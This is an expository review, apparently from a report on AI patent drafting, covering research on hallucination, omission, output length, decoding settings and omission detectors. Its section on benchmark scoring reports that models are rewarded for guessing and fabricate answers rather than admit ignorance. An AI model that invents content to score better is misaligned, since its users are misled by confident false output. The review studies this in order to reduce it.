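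In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on facts about fictional people, such as their university and year of birth. When every training fact of one type was new, accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. The model's attention to the person's name in the question also fell, and it relied more on the surrounding words. Adding a small number of known facts late in training restored much of the attention and the accuracy. The paper did not test fine-tuning on patents, but if that had a similar effect, a model might attend less to the words that set an invention apart and describe a typical device instead.

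### Errors as misclassified outputs

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes a more general argument. It connects the errors a model makes when writing with the errors it would make when judging whether a text is valid. An earlier version of the argument, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), covered neither prompts nor answers such as "I don't know".

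Let V be the set of valid outputs and E the set of plausible but wrong ones. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid texts from the training data and half are random errors from E. Any language model can take this test if its probabilities serve as the judgment: an output counts as valid if the model would write it with a probability above 1/|E|. Then:

generation error rate ≥ 2 × classification error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

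The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model's own outputs pass the threshold and how often the training texts do. Initial training tends to keep δ small, because if δ were large, scaling the model's probabilities up or down would lower its loss.

The factor of two comes from how the test weights errors. Each wrong output makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model accepts a wrong output only if its probability of writing it is above 1/|E|, more than twice that share. The model can also reject valid texts because it gives them too little probability. If the model is well calibrated, most of the missing probability has to go to wrong outputs.

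For example, a question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.5%. If a well-calibrated model misclassified 20% of the test items, then by the bound at least 39% of its answers would be wrong. Kalai and colleagues also show that, under the simplifying assumption that facts are random and unrelated, the error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear only once in the training data.

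The bound applies to models after initial training, but later training could in principle teach them to admit ignorance when unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that popular tests discourage this, because a blank answer scores zero while a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined grade answers as right or wrong. The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented content.

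OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and only 26% wrong because it declined to answer the rest, but a ranking by accuracy alone still puts o4-mini ahead.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the incentive on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if the answers disagreed. This lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, but raised its score from 0.43 to 0.52 under scoring that deducts a point for each wrong answer. All four models showed the same pattern.

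In another condition, the prompt stated the penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer loses L points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), which is 75% for a penalty of 3. The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, every model would have scored higher by never answering.

The experiment shows that a developer who ranks models by accuracy would reject a method that reduces fabrication. But it changed the prompts and the scoring, not the training, so the idea that such rankings made the models guess in the first place is still an inference.

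### When the facts are in the source

Kalai and colleagues also prove a version of the bound for models that respond to a prompt. For drafting, the prompt would be the inventor's notes, and a valid output would be a draft with no unsupported content. The birthday argument is much weaker here, because the model doesn't need to have learned the facts beforehand. The bound depends instead on how well the model's probabilities separate supported drafts from unsupported ones. The Korean court test suggests that strong models can do this well when someone asks them directly.

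However, a model can still answer incorrectly when the facts are in the prompt. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The word was in the question, but the model processes tokens instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells out the word while reasoning, counts correctly. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) found that one invented statement makes the next more likely, so missing knowledge doesn't fully explain errors in long answers from memory either.

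The argument applies best to drafting where the source has a gap. If the notes describe a chemical reaction but give no temperature, the model is in the same position as with an unknown birthday. It can omit the temperature, ask for it or make one up. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading gives no credit for omitting doubtful details or requesting clarification. Grading a draft only on how many elements of the granted claims it covers would have the same effect. A guessed element with a 30% chance of matching would add 0.3 elements to the expected score, while leaving the gap would add nothing.

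Models can differ widely in how often they guess. In OpenAI's SimpleQA figures, gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions and o4-mini only 1%, which suggests that language models don't have to guess often. But SimpleQA supplies no source, so we can't tell from these figures which model would invent fewer claim elements. A patent claim also has no obvious place for a model to write "I don't know", as it could in answer to a factual question. Human drafters solve this problem with a note to the inventor, and a drafting tool could do the same if its developer rewarded it for asking.

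### Longer answers and demanding templates

Many developers also train models on preferences. People or other models compare two answers, and training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. If the judges tend to favor longer and fuller answers, the model learns to add detail, and once it has included all the detail in the source, anything more has to come from outside it.

Becker and colleagues provide some indirect evidence by testing the public versions of OLMo 3 7B from before and after preference training. Their figures imply that the average answer on varied subjects grew from 18.1 checkable claims to 20.8, and that unsupported claims per answer rose from 4.0 to 4.9. Biographies also grew, from 30.8 claims to 38.1, but the unsupported share fell from 69% to 54%. After the training, the model refused to write 200 of the biographies instead of 9, probably those of the people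 it knew least about.

Models with preference training therefore gave fuller answers, but the share of invented content was not consistently higher. The comparison can't separate the effect of a preference for longer answers from the effects of everything else in the preference data. To isolate the effect of length, a developer would have to train on pairs of answers matched for length and see whether the additions declined.

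Templates create a similar pressure during drafting. Patent descriptions usually include alternative embodiments, numerical ranges and a list of advantages. If a prompt requires three embodiments and the notes describe only one, the model has to invent two or write fewer than required.

The PAP2PAT tests are the closest measurement. Knappich and colleagues had Qwen2-72B write patent descriptions from a research paper and an outline of headings and short bullet points, then repeated the task without the paper or without the outline. The last column shows how far the human-written patent or the paper supported the generated description.

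| Input | Average length (tokens) | Support score |
|---|---|---|
| Paper and outline | 2,800 | 72.4 |
| Outline only | 3,500 | 66.6 |
| Paper only | 2,000 | 75.3 |

Without the paper, the model wrote 25% more text, and a smaller share of it was supported. Removing the outline raised the support score by about 3 points, but the text was also shorter, which could explain the difference.

These figures may understate how much an ordinary template leads models to add unsupported content. Another model had made each outline from the real patent, so the patent contained material for every heading, and a guess that happened to match it counted as supported. A standard form might require a temperature range or a list of materials that the inventor never considered. No one varied the template while keeping the source and length fixed, so its effect is still mostly inferred.

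An invented advantage can do more damage than an invented variant. In Europe, the essential elements of a claim depend on the problem that the invention is described as solving. Suppose a template has a section for advantages, and the model writes there that the lighted pencil solves the problem of writing in the rain. An examiner could then ask why claim 1 doesn't require a waterproof seal. The claim may have included every essential element of the pencil the inventor described, but it now omits the seal needed for the advantage the model invented.

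## How do length and decoding affect both errors?

A model has more chances to omit a required element and to add an unsupported one in a longer draft. Suppose a set of claims must recite 30 elements, and each has a 98% chance of appearing in the draft. If those chances are independent, all 30 appear in 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, of drafts. With 60 elements, only about 30% of drafts are complete.

It is unrealistic to assume that omissions are independent, because elements tend to be lost together. A model that skips one paragraph of the description loses every element that appears only there, and a draft that stops early loses everything that should have come at the end. If the 30 elements formed ten groups of three, and each group was always either fully present or fully missing, 82% of drafts would be complete at the same average omission rate of 2%. At that average, the share of complete drafts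 could be as high as 98% (if every faulty draft lost everything) or as low as 40% (if no draft lost more than one element). An attorney therefore can't tell from the average omission rate alone how many drafts will need repair.

### Coverage and factuality in long patent descriptions

PAP2PAT, a dataset of patents paired with research papers, gives the clearest measurements of the effect of length. Knappich and colleagues had open models from 2023 and 2024 write each patent's description from the paired paper and an outline of the patent.

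The researchers measured coverage by sampling ten sentences from the real patent and scoring how well the generated description entailed each one. They measured factuality by sampling ten sentences from the generated description and checking them against the real patent and the paper together. A real patent checked against itself scores about 89, which is the practical ceiling on both measures.

Qwen2-72B wrote patent descriptions that averaged 16% of the length of the real ones when it wrote each in a single call. Models wrote only 2,000 to 3,000 tokens per call, even when the researchers asked for more. Knappich and colleagues therefore split the outline into chunks and made a separate call for each, which included the paragraphs of the source paper most relevant to that chunk. Using smaller chunks increased the number of calls and the length of the description.

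| Text scored | Length, as share of real patent | Coverage | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B, one call | 16% | 40.3 | 72.4 |
| Qwen2-72B, chunks of 2,000 tokens | 45% | 44.1 | 67.9 |
| Qwen2-72B, chunks of 400 tokens | 100% | 46.8 | 65.3 |
| Llama-3 8B, chunks of 2,000 tokens | 53% | 40.3 | 65.7 |
| Llama-3 8B, fine-tuned, same chunks | 152% | 42.0 | 52.1 |
| The outline by itself | 8% | 39.7 | 61.9 |
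| The research paper by itself | 45% | 44.8 | 89.0 |

Moving from a single-call description to a full-length one raised Qwen2-72B's coverage by 6.5 points and lowered its factuality by 7.1 points. The drop in factuality understates the extra checking needed, because the text also became more than six times as long. If the gap between the factuality score and 89 is roughly the unsupported share of the text, that share grew from 16% to 23%, and the full-length description would contain about nine times as much unsupported text.

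The gain in coverage is less impressive next to the scores of the inputs alone. The bare outline scored almost as high as the one-call description, and the unedited paper came within 2 points of the full-length one. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable. The patents include content on applications and practical benefits that the papers lack, so a model that used only the paper and the outline could not reach 89 without guessing.

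Two patent attorneys also assessed drafts made with the 2,000-token chunks for ten patents on language processing. They expected substantial time savings in 8 of their 15 assessments. They mainly complained that the drafts lacked technical detail and used wording that limited the invention, such as "the system includes" a component where "may include" would have kept it optional.

Fine-tuning Llama-3 8B on the paired documents made its drafts sound more like patents, raising a style score from 43.2 to 59.4, but it cut factuality by 13.6 points. The model also sometimes repeated a passage until it reached the length limit. Deleting the repetition shortened the drafts to 95% of the length of the real patents but raised factuality only to 53.4, so repetition doesn't explain the drop. Training on patents that contain details missing from their paired papers may explain it better.

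When outlines grew from about 37 to 150 bullet points per patent, Qwen2-72B's coverage and factuality both increased, though the output did not get longer. The trade-off between the two is therefore not fixed. However, the extra bullet points came from the same patents used to score the output, and in practice an attorney would have to write them.

### Why models stop early

The low limits on output length in 2024 came largely from fine-tuning. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LongWriter*, asked eight models for texts of up to 30,000 words, and none wrote much more than 2,000. They then fine-tuned GLM-4-9B on three versions of the same data, leaving out answers longer than 500, 1,000 or 2,000 words. The longest answers from the resulting models were about 600, 900 and 1,800 words. Adding 6,000 examples of 2,000 to 32,000 words to the fine-tuning data raised the limit above 10,000 words.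 The models' initial training had included much longer texts, but they had been trained on hardly any examples of long answers.

Splitting the task gets around the limit without retraining, but makes the text somewhat less consistent. Bai and colleagues had GPT-4o plan a text and then write it paragraph by paragraph, producing up to 20,000 words. The text was less coherent when GPT-4o wrote the paragraphs in parallel, without seeing the earlier ones. The PAP2PAT chunks have the same weakness, because each call receives the outline of the earlier chunks but not their text. One chunk could call a part the "shaft" and another could call it the "barrel".

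*On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025 on documents of up to 500 sections. Some stopped early with a remark such as "I hope these sections are helpful", and others wrote the first few sections and then skipped to the last. When asked for 100 sections, DeepSeek-V3 wrote an average of 21 and GPT-4o mini wrote an average of 7. In two small Qwen models, attention to the instructions normally spiked at the start of each section, but this pattern broke down around the point of failure. The paper treats this as a correlation, not a proven cause.

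Their remedy works during decoding by setting the probability of the token that ends the text to zero until the last section, and raising the probability of the next heading once a section is long enough. It increased Qwen2.5-7B's average output from 445 words to 15,651. The tasks, such as writing stories and computer code, had no source to stay faithful to. In a patent draft, the same method would prevent a missing final section, but if the inventor's notes had run out, the model would have to invent something to fill it.

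Current models can write far more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a maximum output of 128,000 tokens, and Anthropic gives the same limit for Claude Fable 5.1. That is enough for about seven average-length patents.

Many models now write past length limits. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, cuts off each brief at 3,000 words. Ten of the 16 models exceeded that limit in at least a third of their briefs. Claude Opus 5 averaged 3,654 words and exceeded it in 27 of 30 briefs, while GPT-6 Astra averaged 2,333 words and never did. Any tool that truncates drafts this way loses whatever comes last, which in a patent is usually the claims.

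A model's reasoning can also use up the tokens available for its answer. In a coding test in *GVS5H* (2026), reasoning and answer shared a limit of 128,000 tokens. Qwen3.8-27B reached that limit in 150 of 500 runs, while two GPT-5.6 models never did. When the limit was raised to 250,000 tokens, Qwen3.8-27B still reached it in 124 runs.

### Unsupported content near the end

Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, studied where unsupported content appears in a summary. Four models from 2024 summarized documents of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, and the longer summaries were up to 30% of the document's length. The researchers split each summary into single facts, scored how well the document supported each one, and averaged the scores within each fifth of the summary.

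For most models, the last part of the summary scored lowest. This drop was larger in long summaries but hardly depended on the length of the source. Llama 3.1 8B's scores dropped this way on encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and government reports. The exception was Mistral 7B, which often scored as high or higher on the last part of its summaries than on the rest.

Human writers don't seem to show the same late decline in support. In their news summaries, support dipped in the middle and recovered by the end, so the decline isn't just a feature of how summaries work. Yang and colleagues suggest that models attend more to their own text and less to the source as they write. Llama's attention shifted this way in its final sentences and Mistral's did not, but a difference between two models is weak evidence that the shift causes the decline.

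They also tried several remedies with Llama 3.1 8B on articles of 7,000 tokens. The scores run from 0 to 1.

| Method | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 | Part 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Summarize chunks of the source, then merge | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Version fine-tuned on long answers | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Decoding that favors the source (AdaCAD) | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.64 |

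Working in chunks nearly removed the late decline. AdaCAD, which gives the source more weight when the source conflicts with what the model learned in training, improved every part except the last. The end of a long patent draft is therefore worth checking at least as carefully as the beginning, although these were small models and the size of the effect may differ in current ones.

### Does one invention lead to the next?

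The late decline may occur because errors compound. Once a model has invented a component, it continues from text that includes that component. Chakrabarti tested this in answers that Qwen3 models wrote from memory, checking each statement by web search. In the 8B model, 50% of statements that followed an unsupported statement were also unsupported, compared with 29% of those that followed a supported one, a ratio of 1.71. In the smallest model (0.6B), the ratio was only 1.08.

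These figures cover only answers that contained both supported and unsupported statements. That excludes topics on which the model's knowledge was complete or absent, where errors would cluster anyway. This only partly solves the problem, because the model's knowledge still varied across the remaining answers.

Chakrabarti provides stronger evidence from an intervention. After a smaller model's first unsupported statement, a larger model was used to detect risky points and steer the smaller model away from tokens on which the two disagreed unusually strongly. This reduced later unsupported statements by 35% to 74% across six models, which shows that changing the decoding can prevent many of them. The method isn't a practical drafting tool because it needs the larger model at every step.

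Larger models invent less, although the paper's title, in which reliability "scales inversely", could suggest that they invent more. On one set of questions, the fitted share of unsupported statements rose from 11% at the start of an answer to about 28% at the end for Qwen3 32B, and from 63% to about 72% for the 0.6B model. The larger model's share grew faster in relative terms, but it ended far below where the smaller model's share began.

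Research on models that describe images suggests a different explanation. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, also found that invented objects appeared mostly late in a description. But when they cropped the pictures to about a third of their area, the invented objects appeared earlier. They argue that the model runs out of things it can recognize and keeps adding objects to make the description seem complete, so length itself isn't the cause.

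A second test put some true sentences about the picture into the prompt, and the invented details again came earlier. The added sentences also lengthened the text that the model was continuing, which makes this result harder to interpret and weaker evidence than the cropped pictures.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If one unsupported addition leads to others, a drafting tool should check each passage before writing the next. If the model has run out of material, the tool should prompt the inventor for more or produce a shorter draft. Researchers could distinguish the two causes by inserting an unsupported component halfway through some drafts, keeping the notes and length the same, and counting the unsupported additions that follow. Neither study tested drafting from written notes, where both causes could operate.

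### Temperature and top-p

Most effects of decoding settings on patent claims have to be inferred from how the settings work, because the direct evidence comes from other kinds of text.

Temperature controls how strongly the model favors its most probable tokens. At temperature T, each probability is raised to the power 1/T, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. In the earlier pencil example, the model gave 0.7 to the token that leads to the switch and 0.3 to ending the claim without it. The switch is missing from 36% of drafts at temperature 1.5, 30% at 1, 16% at 0.5, and none at zero, where the model always picks the most probable token.

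Lowering the temperature only helps if the model already gives the right continuation the highest probability. At a temperature of zero, a model that gives a probability of 0.6 to ending the claim would omit the switch every time, and one that gives 0.6 to an unsupported switch would add it to every draft. Low temperature makes drafts more alike, which a reviewer could mistake for a sign that they are correct.

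Unsupported statements can cluster even at temperature zero. Chakrabarti repeated the test for clustering on 32 prompts at three temperatures. For the 8B model, an unsupported statement was 1.66 times as likely after another unsupported one at temperature zero, 2.09 times at 0.5 and 1.80 times at 1.

Top-p sampling removes improbable tokens by choosing only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Suppose the next word is "attached" with probability 0.70, "fixed" with 0.22, "glued" with 0.05, and something else with 0.03. With p set to 0.9, only "attached" and "fixed" remain. This prevents the model from adding "glued" as a needless limitation. But if the source describes an unusual invention in which the glue is essential, the same setting removes the right word.

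### Beam search and repetition penalties

Beam search develops several partial texts side by side and chooses the one with the highest total probability. Every additional token multiplies the total by a number below one, so the method favors short texts. Suppose the model continues the pencil claim with probability 0.7 and then needs six more tokens to describe the switch, each with probability 0.85. The complete claim scores 0.7 × 0.85⁶, or 0.26, while the claim without the switch scores 0.30. Beam search would omit the switch, even though the model would include it 70% of the time when sampling. He et al. point to an extreme case from machine translation, where the highest-scoring translation could be empty. Dividing the log-probability by the length reduces the bias.

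Repetition penalties lower the score of tokens that have already appeared. They can stop loops, but they also discourage the exact repetition that antecedent basis depends on. Suppose the model would choose "shaft" with probability 0.9 and "body" with 0.1, and the penalty subtracts 0.5 from a token's score for each earlier use. After four uses of "shaft", its probability falls to 0.55. If the model then writes "body", a reader might wonder whether it is a different part.

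In tests by He and colleagues, a repetition penalty raised Qwen2.5-7B's average output from 445 to 2,967 words, but a quality score for stories fell from 86.7% to 76.7%. Knappich and colleagues instead detected loops and deleted them afterwards, which seems safer for patents because repetition is normal in them. By their measure, phrases recur 71% more often in patents than in research papers.

### Constrained decoding

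Constrained decoding gives zero probability to any token that would break a rule. Knappich and colleagues used it to make the model include every heading in the outline. A similar rule could require claims to be numbered consecutively and to refer only to earlier claims. In principle, a rule could also restrict what follows the word "the" to terms the claim has already introduced, although it would need exceptions for phrases such as "the top of the shaft".

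Decoding rules that require certain headings or fields guarantee a document's format but not its content. A model can write a required heading and still omit the essential element that belongs under it. A mandatory field, like a demanding template, can also force the model to make up information unless the rule allows "not stated".

### Choosing the parent claim while writing

A dependent claim has to refer to the right earlier claim, called its parent. Suppose claim 2 adds a switch to the lighted pencil and claim 3 requires "the switch" to be waterproof. If claim 3 refers to claim 1 instead of claim 2, "the switch" has no antecedent basis.

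In *Pointer-Augmented Autoregressive Generation of Patent Claims with Joint Topology and Content Decoding*, Yoo, Wu and Cao (2026) extended Llama-3 8B with a pointer, a component that selects the parent of each dependent claim. When the model starts a dependent claim, the pointer compares the model's internal state at that moment with its state at the end of each earlier claim in the same group. They trained the pointer together with the model, then trained the model further to prefer better sets of claims over worse ones, with more weight on serious faults.

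The pointer chose the same parent as the real patent for 79.0% of dependent claims. Its accuracy was 92.5% for claims that refer directly to an independent claim, but fell to 52.4% for those three steps further down the chain. A rule that always chose the independent claim would be right for every claim in the first group and no others. The published accuracies imply that this rule would be right for at most about two-thirds of dependent claims, so the pointer is more accurate overall.

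Whether it improves the wording is less clear. Yoo and colleagues measured the share of phrases such as "the switch" that had a matching earlier introduction:

- 0.292 after ordinary fine-tuning
- 0.391 after fine-tuning on claims with markers at their boundaries
- 0.346 after adding the pointer and a related training objective
- 0.478 after the preference training

The score fell when the pointer was added. Yoo and colleagues attribute this to longer chains of claims, which make references harder to get right. The final rise came from training that directly rewarded this score. Even then, more than half of the references had no match under the automatic rule.

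The pointer also doesn't force the text to name the parent claim it selects, and the named parent matched the selected one in only 78.7% of dependent claims. Allowing the text to use only the selected claim number would make the two match, but the text would then repeat the pointer's mistakes.

Two patent practitioners rated 200 test cases and gave the full system 4.21 out of 5 for structure, compared with 3.62 for ordinary fine-tuning. Yoo and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The test limited every model to 1,024 tokens of output. Claim sets in the dataset's training patents averaged 970 tokens, so many real sets would not have fit, and some required elements would have been missing whatever the model did.

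## How can a missing element be detected?

To find a missing element, a reviewer has to go back through the source, because tracing each statement in the draft to its source won't reveal what was left out. Williams similarly notes that a citation checker can catch an invented case in an AI-written court filing but won't reveal that the filing ignores binding decisions of the state's appeal courts. One New York judge calls this kind of omission a major problem with AI-generated filings.

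A language model that reviews a draft has the same difficulty, and several experiments have measured it.

### Finding deleted lines

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, gave 14 models the original of a text and a copy with about 10% of its lines deleted, and asked them to list the missing lines. The 4,302 test items were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to computer code. The two versions together averaged only about 5,000 tokens. The score, F1, combines precision (the share of the listed lines that were really missing) with recall (the share of the missing lines that the model listed):

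F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that copied out the whole original would have a recall of 100% but a precision of 10%, for an F1 of 18%.

The best average scores were 71.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 69.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both with reasoning switched on. GPT-4o scored 42.0%. In a reversed test of three of the models, the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of deleting lines. These models scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code.

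Fu and colleagues suggest that the attention mechanism is responsible, because a deleted line leaves no token to attend to. To test this, they put the marker "missing line" wherever they had deleted a line. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average (without reasoning) rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2% to 62.1%. The gains fit the hypothesis but don't prove it, because the marker also reveals how many lines are missing and where. Markers aren't a practical remedy either, because the gaps would have to be found before they could be marked.

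Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is discouraging for anyone checking a claim that lacks a single element.

The leaderboard for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* lists only the original 14 models, but at least one newer model has solved part of the benchmark. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a paper on reproducing AI evaluations, reports that Claude 4 Sonnet scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on number sequences. On code, the hardest part, it scored 23% with one prompt and 45% with another.

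*The Text Uncanny Valley* (Tong, Xu et al., 2026) extended the test to 100 commercial contracts, mainly using GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The inserted lines matched the style of the document, which is a fairer comparison than using lines from Harry Potter, and the models still found inserted lines more easily than deleted ones. Stray spaces inside words, which scanning software often leaves behind, made the models worse at finding deletions, and a moderate number of them did more harm than a space between every pair of letters. A drafter who works from a scanned disclosure should therefore clean up the text before asking a model to check anything against it.

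A simple file-comparison program would get every item in *AbsenceBench* right and is the better tool for comparing two versions of a claim, such as the text before and after an amendment. It can't compare an inventor's notes with a claim, because the two express the same content in different words.

### Clinical notes with one known error

Fox and colleagues, who also ran the 2026 count of AI scribes' errors, tested that harder task in August 2026. They built 500 pairs of clinical notes, in which one note was complete and the other contained one known error. The error was an omission in 298 pairs and added or altered content in the other 202.

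The answer key for each consultation was a list of the facts in its transcript. A model wrote the list without seeing any note, and three further model calls audited it. The researchers repaired a note until it contained every fact on the list, then removed one fact to make its twin. Removing a fact was harder than they expected, because 32% of the facts in a note appeared in more than one place. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, only 71 passed a check by other models.

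The researchers tested eight designs for an LLM judge that reads the transcript and a note. The designs combined three choices: whether the judge looked only for unsupported content or also for missing content, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether they asked it once or eight times. All eight used the same GPT-family model with no reasoning.

The main measure, paired discrimination, is the share of pairs in which the judge scored the faulty note below its complete twin, counting a tie as half. Random guessing would give 0.50. The last two columns show how often each design flagged a note judged without its twin.

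| Judge looks for | Answer | Times asked | Added or altered content | Omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported content | Yes/no | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Unsupported content | Yes/no | 8 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Unsupported content | Score | 1 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Unsupported content | Score | 8 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
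| Both | Yes/no | 1 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Both | Yes/no | 8 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Both | Score | 1 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Both | Score | 8 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Across the eight judge designs, discrimination was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Four of the designs were not asked to look for missing content, which slightly lowers the omission range, but the four that were asked still reached only 0.54 to 0.63. The two that flagged the most omissions also flagged about a third of the complete notes.

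A Gemini model showed the same gap on two of the designs, with 0.95 and 0.96 on added or altered content and 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions. But it was more useful on single notes. With the prompt that asked for a score and covered missing content, it caught about 20% of the omissions and flagged fewer than 4% of the complete notes. The Gemini model's reasoning couldn't be switched off, so the comparison is imperfect.

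Human reviewers may not have this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, whether omissions or false statements. The task was different, so the comparison is only rough.

### Rewording, voting and prompt optimization

Asking the same question in different ways didn't produce a usable detector, which the researchers defined as one that beats chance while flagging no more than 10% of complete notes. Asking it eight times instead of once raised discrimination on omissions by an average of 0.036.

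Rewording the prompt had a larger effect in one case. The researchers' company sells evaluation tools, and the prompt for its own judge included the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting the line lowered the detection of omissions from 16.4% to 13.1%. Replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised detection to 25.6%, and the share of complete notes flagged stayed at 12.1%. The false alarms were above the limit with all three wordings.

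They also tried GEPA, an optimizer in which a model reads a judge's mistakes and rewrites the judge's prompt. One rewritten prompt improved discrimination by 5.2 points on the notes used to select it, but was 2.3 points worse than the original on held-out notes. Another gained 0.4 points on held-out notes.

These failures don't rule out prompt optimization, because the optimizer tested every prompt on a model that wasn't allowed to reason. The winning prompt from an earlier run told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and check them one by one, which takes many tokens. When the model was later allowed to reason, that prompt's discrimination on omissions rose from 0.55 to 0.67, making the prompt one of the two methods that worked.

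### Listing the facts and checking each one

Both successful methods replace the question "Is anything missing?" with a series of questions such as "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" A model can answer each one by looking for something specific.

The first method is a pipeline in which one model call lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note. A second call removes weak entries and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral, which leaves about 38 facts per consultation. The judge then checks whether each fact is present in the note. If any critical fact is absent, the pipeline flags the note and names the missing fact. It caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones.

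The second method uses the optimizer's prompt with a high reasoning budget, so the model lists and checks the facts within a single call. The researchers ran it three times and flagged a note if most runs scored it below 10 out of 10. It caught 36.9% of the omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete notes. They put the cost at about $0.05 a note, compared with $0.45 for the pipeline. The method gives only a score, so a reviewer still has to find what is missing.

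Giving a judge a list of facts helps it detect omissions, but asking for a separate verdict on each fact helps more. On a set of 151 pairs, a judge without the list had a discrimination of 0.57 on omissions. Adding the list but still asking for one overall score raised this to 0.63, and asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.79.

Averaging those verdicts would lose most of their benefit, because one missing fact out of 38 barely changes the average. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. At the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%, the average score detected 7.6% of the omissions, while the rule about critical facts detected 20.6%. A coverage score for a set of claims has the same weakness, because it can be high even when claim 1 lacks the one element that makes the invention work.

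The following example applies the published rates to 1,000 drafts, 300 of which have an omission. It assumes that the rates are the same for patent drafts as for the test notes, which no one has checked.

| Method | Omissions found | Omissions missed | Complete drafts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge (both kinds of error, score, asked 8 times) | 25 | 275 | 46 | 35% |
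| Pipeline | 74 | 226 | 19 | 80% |
| Single call with reasoning | 111 | 189 | 43 | 72% |

A flag from either of the new methods is worth acting on, but the lack of a flag is only weak evidence that nothing is missing. Before any check, a draft has a 30% chance of containing an omission. That chance is still 25% if the pipeline doesn't flag the draft, and 22% if the single call doesn't.

Both methods missed nearly all omissions where the missing fact also appeared elsewhere in the note. For example, a note might leave a finding out of the examination section but mention it in the diagnosis. Of 57 such omissions, the pipeline caught none and the single call caught 4. In about 90% of these cases the other mention was under a different heading, so Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately.

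The methods also need recalibrating for real drafts. On 261 notes from commercial scribes, the pipeline flagged 22.4% of the notes in which an earlier review had confirmed no error, and the single call flagged 44.2%. Some of these flags were probably correct, because the earlier review used a strict definition of an error. With a new threshold, the single call caught 32.2% of the omissions at a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. The pipeline flagged 45 notes with a confirmed omission, and in 34 of them a flag named the fact confirmed as missing.

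The pipeline may have had an advantage on the constructed notes because the researchers had built the benchmark by a similar method, listing facts from a transcript. They respond that a simpler list-based checker with different prompts did about as well on paired discrimination. The pipeline and the plain judge gave different verdicts on 35 notes, and a physician who reviewed a sample of ten agreed with the pipeline on all ten. The physician didn't know which verdict came from which system, but was an author of the study.

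### Learning what matters from past summaries

In the pipeline, a model decides which facts are critical. *OmitEHR* (November 2026) instead learns this from summaries that clinicians wrote. It used GPT-5-mini to mark which of the 2.9 million sentences in the records of 5,000 hospital admissions were reflected in the clinician's own summary, then trained a small model to predict the clinicians' choices from the record alone.

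To check an AI-written summary, the small model ranks the sentences in the patient's record, and a language model checks whether the summary covers the top 100. Any of these sentences that the summary doesn't cover is a possible omission. The check costs $0.03 to $0.13 per summary, and the language model's cost doesn't grow with the length of the record.

Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked possible omissions in each of 25 summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also reviewed the top ten from a version of the method in which GPT-5-mini judged importance. They did not know which version had produced each candidate.

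| How the method judged importance | Confirmed by at least one clinician | Confirmed by both |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from past summaries | 56.4% | 28.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 33.2% | 6.8% |

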